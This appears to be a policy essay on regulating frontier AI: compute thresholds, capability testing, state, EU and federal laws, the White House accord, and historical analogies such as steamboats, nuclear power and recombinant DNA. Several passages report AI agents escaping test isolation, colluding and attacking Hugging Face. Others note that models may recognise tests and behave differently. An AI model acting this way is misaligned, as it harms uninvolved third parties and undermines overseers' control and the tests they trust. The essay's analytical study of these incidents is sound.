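| EU AI Act (these duties began in August 2025) | 10^25 operations | Testing, measures against "systemic risk", incident reports and security |
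| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | A public report on each new model, with further duties for developers that take in more than $500 million a year |

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that used the 10^26 threshold, partly because he worried that smaller models might prove equally dangerous and that the public might feel falsely secure. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that uses the same threshold.

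In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence for Newsom's earlier view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and said that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used.

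Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next, and about 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Within two years, developers could match a model that had crossed the American line while using too few operations to reach the European one.

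California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as one. A company could therefore release the strongest model in the world without having to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so the public has lost little so far, but its access depends on the company's choice. Kaplan's figures are also a company's statement about itself. Developers seldom publish how many operations they used, so regulators without access to the records cannot easily check the figure, although they chose this measure because they expected it to be easy to verify.

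The EU allowed for this problem better than California did. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is risky, but the developer may argue that it is not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as risky, using evidence such as test results and the number of business customers. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

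Some American legislators want rules that depend on the company as well as the model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would set duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Officials can measure a company's size without knowing how it trained its models. But a small firm that trained a powerful model efficiently would face lighter duties than a large firm with a weaker one.

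### Testing what a model can do

A rule could instead apply to models that can do dangerous things, which is closer to what worries people. Officials would then need a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. For hacking, testers work roughly as follows:

1. They build a copy of a company's network, cut it off from the internet and hide a file in it.
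2. They give the model the tools a hacker would use and ask it to fetch the file. Some testers use a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, so that they do not mistake a refusal for inability.
3. They repeat the attempt many times, and record how often the model succeeds and how far it gets when it fails.
4. They compare the results with a level they set beforehand, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help.

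A model's success in such a test is good evidence that it is dangerous, but its failure is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a model can complete an attack once in every 100 attempts. A test of ten attempts will miss this about 90% of the time, while a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The testers may also have given the model poor tools, and models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs new risks.

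The American government began testing frontier models through agreements with their developers. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, arranged with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies.

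### A classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It abandoned computing power as a trigger and told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, would decide, after consulting other officials, which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies had 60 days to design the system.

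A rule that depends on a model's abilities requires somebody to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The order solves this problem by letting a developer ask the government about a model it is still building. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

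The Congressional Research Service said this could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the problem. The order is also mostly about cybersecurity, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet its test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision. The article also recommends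 that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody outside government knows how to qualify.

There is good reason to keep the test secret. Attackers could learn what to try from a published benchmark, and developers could train a model to pass or fail it. The NSA knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency. But it breaks into foreign systems as part of its job, so a model that hacks well is useful to it as well as worrying. The proposal for outside assessors would keep the test secret and add a second opinion, but it would cause some delay.

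The government has not always relied on companies to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, American companies already need permission for their strongest models, although the executive order disclaims any licence. Because the standard is classified, a company contesting a refusal would have no published test to cite.

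### Promises in writing

A regulator that cannot judge a model may still be able to judge whether its developer keeps its commitments. Anthropic published the first safety framework, which tied extra safeguards to specified dangerous abilities, in September 2023, and the other leading developers have since issued their own. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. The framework made uncertainty a reason for caution, as its supporters had hoped.

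Companies can revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so publicly, and only after checking that overall risk would not rise much. Even so, a rival's release could lead a more careful company to weaken its commitments.

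SB 53 turns such promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days, but the state does not judge whether the framework is good. The developer must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

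*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends this restraint. It starts from much the same dilemma that David Collingridge described. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims, so that legislators will know more when they write the next law.

The argument depends on the government getting the right evidence, but the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test and injures nobody, the incident may not meet either definition. Ziosi and her co-writers accept that California needs to ensure that the government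 gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want stronger evaluation and a plan for AI that automates its own development.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill, the RAISE Act, that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill in December 2025, and the final law resembles California's. Illinois followed in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

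EU law goes further, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one accepted way to do this. Companies that sign the code examine four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They decide what level of risk is acceptable, justify that level to the Commission and normally bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show their compliance another way.

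| Measure | What the developer does | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publishes a framework, follows it and reports critical incidents within 15 days | The emergency services office receives reports and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but reports within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
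| EU AI Act and code | Assesses and reduces systemic risk | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible limits on sale |
| White House accord | Adopts internal controls, hires an auditor and sets up a board committee | The company's own auditor and board | No penalty |

California's maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. A company is more likely to worry about the lawsuit and the publicity.

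### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary agreement at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to study the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord left open whether the government might later make the companies' commitments law.

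The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

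The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. They will write the standards themselves, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that other people wrote, and can get into serious trouble for approving false accounts. An AI auditor under the accord has no such rules and no official to report to. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law. It still gives journalists and legislators something specific to ask about in January, which the companies' general assurances did not.

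Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had instead asked the Senate for binding government standards with mandatory, independent audits. They complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that the public could not tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments.

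### What outsiders found

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a rare check on a company's account of itself. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

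Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, and the published review still contradicted the company on an important point. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, as they previously had to take Anthropic's. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

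The review is evidence for giving outside reviewers access, because they found an error in the company's own report. It is weaker evidence for relying on voluntary access, because Anthropic decided whether METR could look, what METR could publish and whether the company had reached its own threshold. A developer with more to hide could have refused access from the start.

The break-outs also raise doubts about the tests themselves. In August METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's four cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity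 incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had ignored signs that the outside systems were real.

These companies were testing for dangerous abilities before release, as regulators wanted. An agency that accepts a developer's test results also has to trust the developer to keep the test contained, and the frontier companies had failed to do so. They disclosed what had happened, and some published detailed findings about their own failures, but no American law guaranteed that they would.

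### Old laws for new accidents

Officials who wanted to investigate the break-outs had to find a law that applied. The Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October 2026. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

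Consumer protection law covers part of the problem. If a company falsely tells customers that it keeps dangerous models contained, the Commission can call that deceptive, so a company must be able to support what it says in a published safety framework. The law also forbids "unfair" practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. But the people harmed by a break-out may never have bought anything from the developer, and the Commission has no standard for how securely a company should run a hacking test. It can more easily establish whether Anthropic or OpenAI told the truth than whether the test was safe enough to run.

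European officials have a law written for AI but still have trouble classifying what falls under it. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers thought the exemption for pre-market work put such testing beyond the law's reach.

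The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. That describes a planned trial, and although Hugging Face was a real target, the developers had not planned to attack anybody. The legislators seem to have assumed that a test would either stay in the laboratory or leave it on purpose. In December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, it will probably have to argue over whether an accident during research counts as research under the exemption.

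### How fast may development go?

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers within a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of ability.

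Most existing rules deal with one model at a time, whereas pacing deals with the gap between models, so that testers, legislators and companies can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

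A waiting period is easy to check, but somebody would still have to decide when a model was "much stronger", which raises the same difficulties as testing. A limit on computing would be easier to enforce, but judging by Kaplan's figures, developers could probably keep improving their models without exceeding it.

Other proposals go further. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three in the Senate: Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders' call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None had a timetable for a vote.

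Anthropic has sometimes proposed weaker rules in private than in public. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Under it, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses nearly the same figures to define the risks that companies must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft would have made them the minimum for stopping a release, a much harder test for a government to meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would forestall stronger rules later. Anthropic called the draft's policies sensible. Amodei's essay, which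 proposed stronger rules, appeared the following month.

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defined. The nuclear legislators of 1954 left their equivalent phrase, "adequate protection", undefined.

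Two tougher bills followed. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. In September he had praised the idea of independent monitors inside companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

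All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills in detail.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a licence needed? | No general licence, but models must meet government safety standards | Yes, approval before release | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
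| Who tests? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary, who also gets emergency powers | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Can the regulator limit the pace? | Yes | No | No |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

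The bills differ most over who bears the burden of delay and uncertainty. Under MONITOR, a company cannot release a covered model until it has approval, so a safe model stays off the market if officials are slow or short of staff. Under SAFE, the company must meet the standards, but the Commerce Secretary has to decide to stop it, so the same delays may let a dangerous model through.

Government testers working inside a company can see models that it uses internally and has no plans to sell. SAFE would have them test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use would have covered some of the models behind the 2026 incidents. But the government would need to hire scarce experts and keep them from coming to see the company's problems as their own. Independent organisations could hire faster and specialise, but they might depend on developers for business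 unless the regulator chose which tester examined which company.

SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing office, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into building a model. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue without relying on consumer law.

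The July version of FRONTIER was meant to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.

### The case against

The executive order expressed the opponents' general position, a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went further and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often to keep out new rivals. A company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up.

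The state laws partly address this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and FRONTIER would vary its duties by company size. A licence would be harder on newcomers, because even a small developer would need one if its model was powerful enough. Anthropic's leaked draft suggests another form of capture, in which a company asks for regulation and then helps keep it mild. That would be a reason for legislators to write stricter rules than the company wants rather than give up on rules.

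A second objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States will lose its lead and the dangerous models will arrive anyway. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would also hold China back. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American models were less capable. This is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress depends on copying, and the longer a pause lasted, the more they could do for themselves.

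Perhaps the best argument against licensing is that nobody yet has a reliable pass mark. The regulator would have to approve or refuse a model based on tests that can miss rare abilities, and an approval might reassure the public more than it should. Supporters can answer that officials will not get better tests without getting involved, and that they do not need a precise measure in advance to stop a model after a serious incident. That answer is stronger for SAFE's emergency powers than for MONITOR's licence, which has to work for every covered model from the start.

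The supporters also have a timing problem. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until July 2028.

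## How the four strategies compare, and what carries over to AI

Officials have usually taken about five years to get from the first alarm about a technology to a rule backed by a penalty. The figures in the table start from the first recorded warning or official inquiry. Choosing those starting points takes some judgement, and other choices would change several figures by a few years.

| Case | Question built | Trigger | Judge | Sanction | First alarm to first binding rule |
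|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Would the worst realistic accident expose the neighbours to too much radiation? | Building or running a power reactor | AEC, later NRC | No licence | 1947–1954: 7 years |
| Recombinant DNA, US | How much containment does the experiment need? | Splicing DNA | The university's committee and NIH | Loss of federal grants | 1971–1976: 5 years |
| Embryo research, Britain | Does the project need human embryos, and will it stop by day 14? | Keeping or using a human embryo outside the body | HFEA | No licence, or prison | 1978–1990: 12 years |
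| GM crops, US | Is the plant a pest, is its insecticide safe, and does the food match ordinary food? | Plant-pest DNA or a built-in insecticide (food review is voluntary) | USDA, EPA and FDA | No release, no sale, or seizure | 1982–1987: 5 years |
| GM crops, Europe | Is the release safe for health and the environment? | Use of genetic modification | National authorities, ministers and the Commission | No consent to sell | 1986–1990: 4 years |
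| Online services, US | Does the company carry messages or process information? | Selling communications to the public | FCC | Common-carrier duties | 1966–1971: 5 years |
| Frontier AI | Has the developer planned for severe risks and followed its plan? | Computing power used in training | European Commission and state officials | Fines | 2023–2025: 2 years |

For frontier AI, the period runs from March 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause their largest experiments, to August 2025, when the EU's rules for the most powerful models began to apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came sooner but lasted only 15 months.

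Officials have therefore moved faster on AI than in any of the earlier cases, but AI also changes faster. If algorithms keep improving about sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 over the usual five years. A training run that now occupies 20,000 chips for 58 days would then take a single chip about five months. The rate may not last, but even a much slower one would make a rule based on today's models out of date.

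### Analogy: does the old category track the hazard?

Reasoning by analogy worked when the old category already required evidence about the harm people feared, as pesticide law did for insect-resistant maize. It worked badly for the engineered salmon and for broadband.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell call the FDA's method of regulating new drugs approval regulation. The maker must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government decides whether to grant a licence based at least partly on the results. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple version would fit frontier AI badly, though many people want to regulate frontier models this way.

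One reason is that an AI product is hard to define. Pharmacies sell the same pill that was tested in the trial, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that developers change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, almost every week. Officials could therefore license one version of a model and find customers using another.

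Nobody knows the odds that AI will cause harm. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known. A criminal using a chatbot also searches for ways to make it fail, which a patient's body does not do with a drug.

AI can also harm people who never used it. OpenAI's test, for example, affected Hugging Face, where nobody had volunteered for it. A drug, by contrast, mostly harms the patients who take it, so a trial can measure much of the damage.

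Some hazards of frontier AI have quick tests, which biologists lacked in 1974. Testers can learn within weeks whether a model can break into a copy of a company's network, whereas virologists published their mouse experiment nearly five years after the pause on recombinant DNA began. But a licence requires evidence that a model is safe, and its failure to break in is weak evidence of that.

The power to keep a product off the market carries over best from drug regulation to AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they cannot sell without approval, while rich technology firms often budget for fines.

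American officials did not always have that power over drugs. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, they had to find a dangerous product on sale and prove that it was harmful. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act forbade false statements about a drug's contents but not about what it could cure. Congress did not require makers to prove safety before sale until 1938. Lindsey (2026) tells this story in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* as a warning to those who write AI laws. California's SB 53 is at a similar stage, since it punishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not require a company to show that the risk is low.

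*Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists groundwork they should do first. The White House may have skipped that groundwork. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had created something like an "FDA for AI" in practice. Anthropic had withdrawn its Claude Fable model for weeks because of export controls, and OpenAI had reportedly delayed a model at the White House's request. According to Cato, nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. If so, the government was in effect refusing licences without having published what developers had to show to get one.

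### New bodies: what the steamboat inspectors lacked

Early American steamboats raced one another for passengers, and their boilers often exploded. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that July but needed two more laws before it had a system that worked.

The 1838 act required each boat to have a licence from an inspector, whom the local federal judge appointed. Judges knew little about boilers, and most people who did know about them had money in the industry, which disqualified them. Inspectors had to check that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the act defined neither word. In July 1852 at least 70 people died when the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson after racing a rival. It had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Lindsey infers that an inspector must have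 approved them, because running without a licence was a crime and a jury acquitted the officers.

Congress passed a second act 33 days later. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, required licences for pilots and engineers, and specified how many lifeboats a boat must carry. But it left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana* set off up the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, far beyond its capacity, and a badly patched boiler. Nobody had enforced the existing rules against running with such a boiler, and it exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 people.

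In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service that could write rules, license officers, investigate accidents and limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard does this work today. Lindsey concludes that AI needs precise rules, one expert agency, and control over how people use the technology as well as how companies build it.

The advice about precision is the hardest to apply to AI. By 1852, engineers could draw on decades of boiler explosions to specify what made a boiler safe. Nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for an AI model.

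Expertise is not enough if an agency also has to help the industry grow. The Atomic Energy Commission had far more knowledge than the early steamboat inspectors, yet it approved the Detroit reactor over its own advisers' doubts. The HFEA avoided this problem because Parliament did not ask it to promote embryo research.

Frontier AI currently meets both conditions poorly. Most people who understand the models work for the developers, and all three bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. In 1954 legislators used a shortage of experts to justify a single nuclear agency, and legislators today could make the same argument about AI.

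Ball opposes a central regulator for other reasons. Doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens would lobby it for rules that slow AI down. Congress might also underfund it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has support from both parties but relies on outdated computer systems. And companies would hesitate to share secrets with an agency that could use the information against them.

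History gives some support to Ball's worry about lobbying. Lindsey writes that the largest meat packers first opposed federal inspection in 1906, then backed it after public disgust hurt their sales and Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay for it. The rules burdened smaller competitors more.

The argument about money is weaker, because Ball would have the government authorise and oversee private certifiers, and Congress could underfund that job too. Ball also concedes that the British and American AI institutes have hired capable staff. To keep regulators from growing too close to companies, Lindsey suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices inside power plants but report to administrators elsewhere.

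### Pauses: few people and an answerable question

Biologists observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA although nobody could enforce it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) attributes their compliance to the fact that they were a small community that shared norms and faced a narrow technical question.

Scientists had less success with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2015 some called for a halt to heritable editing of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, and he was later sentenced to three years in prison. When researchers called for a global moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists opposed it. By then more people had a stake in the work, and they were arguing about ethics as well as safety.

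The open letter of March 2023 asked AI developers to pause when there was no agreement about the risk. Vermeer notes that developers, including many who had signed the letter, promptly ignored it.

Frontier AI appears to have few enough developers for a pause to work, but improved algorithms may be changing that. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten large companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each kind of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and warns that large gains in algorithms would weaken the argument. Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models suggests that such gains have already happened.

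A pause also has to hold despite international rivalry. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. Abiri concludes that governments should not give up safety for a lead that disappears so quickly. A developer could instead conclude from the same figures that a company with such a small lead cannot risk stopping.

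Partly for this reason, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of only 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The biologists' pause lasted about seven months, from July 1974 to the end of February 1975.

We can estimate how far each wait would put a company behind a rival that carried on. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the rival would become 34 to 56 per cent more efficient during Amodei's wait, and almost three times as efficient in seven months. These figures assume that the waiting company makes no progress. Amodei's wait would restrict only one use of the new model, so the company's researchers could continue with older models and the real gap would be smaller.

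The biologists paused once, but a company would have to pause again after every much stronger model. A company that produced two such models a year would wait 120 to 180 days, up to half the year. Repeated short pauses could therefore add up to more delay than the biologists' single long one.

The biologists used their seven-month pause to agree on barriers, and learned only later whether the hazard was real. In a pause of 60 to 90 days, testers could check an AI model for known abilities such as hacking, and engineers could add safeguards. But they probably could not tell whether the model would pass hidden faults to its successor, because those faults might appear only once the successor existed.

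Containment is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. Biologists could resume work because they had air locks and weakened bacteria, whereas AI developers rely mainly on cutting test computers off from the internet. After the break-outs of 2026, a company that paused to test a dangerous model could not be sure it had a safe place to do so.

A pause can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some journals held papers back. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to act.

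### Self-governance: who can make refusal expensive?

Self-governance has worked when somebody outside the group could penalize those who refused to follow the rules. NIH could withdraw grants, the FDA could reject a drug, and British IVF researchers knew that Parliament had come close to banning their work. Nobody could punish American websites for ignoring voluntary privacy standards, and most did not meet them.

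CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* gives a similar example from computer security. Many businesses joined a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but an inspector general reported in 2020 that few had shared anything useful.

Aviation has done better. Airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which removes the names before circulating them, so no company has to admit an incident to a competitor or regulator. The incentives may be harder to copy in AI. Passengers who hear of a crash may avoid flying, so each airline gains from its rivals' safety. An AI developer might instead win customers after a rival's accident.

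In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) studied industries that knew more about their own dangers than the public did. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research on lung cancer, and energy companies had internal simulations of future climate damage. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They recommend using the companies' expertise while having outsiders check their claims, under the motto "trust but verify". They also cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

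AI developers are under much more commercial pressure than the biologists at Asilomar, who had careers at stake but, for the most part, no investors. OpenAI's safety framework already takes rivals' releases into account. Companies also cite foreign competition when they argue against regulation. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

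The White House accord of September 2026 includes no penalty, so any leverage has to come from elsewhere. Ball proposes offering developers protection from lawsuits. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did could not be sued over customers' misuse of their models. Their immunity would depend on meeting the standard, whereas Section 230 gave internet companies immunity without requiring anything in return.

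Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but critics had a similar worry about who chose ICANN's trademark panels. The protection Ball offers developers may also be too narrow. In the break-outs of 2026, the models attacked outsiders during the companies' own tests, with no misuse by customers. A developer whose main danger was an accident of that kind would gain little from the protection.

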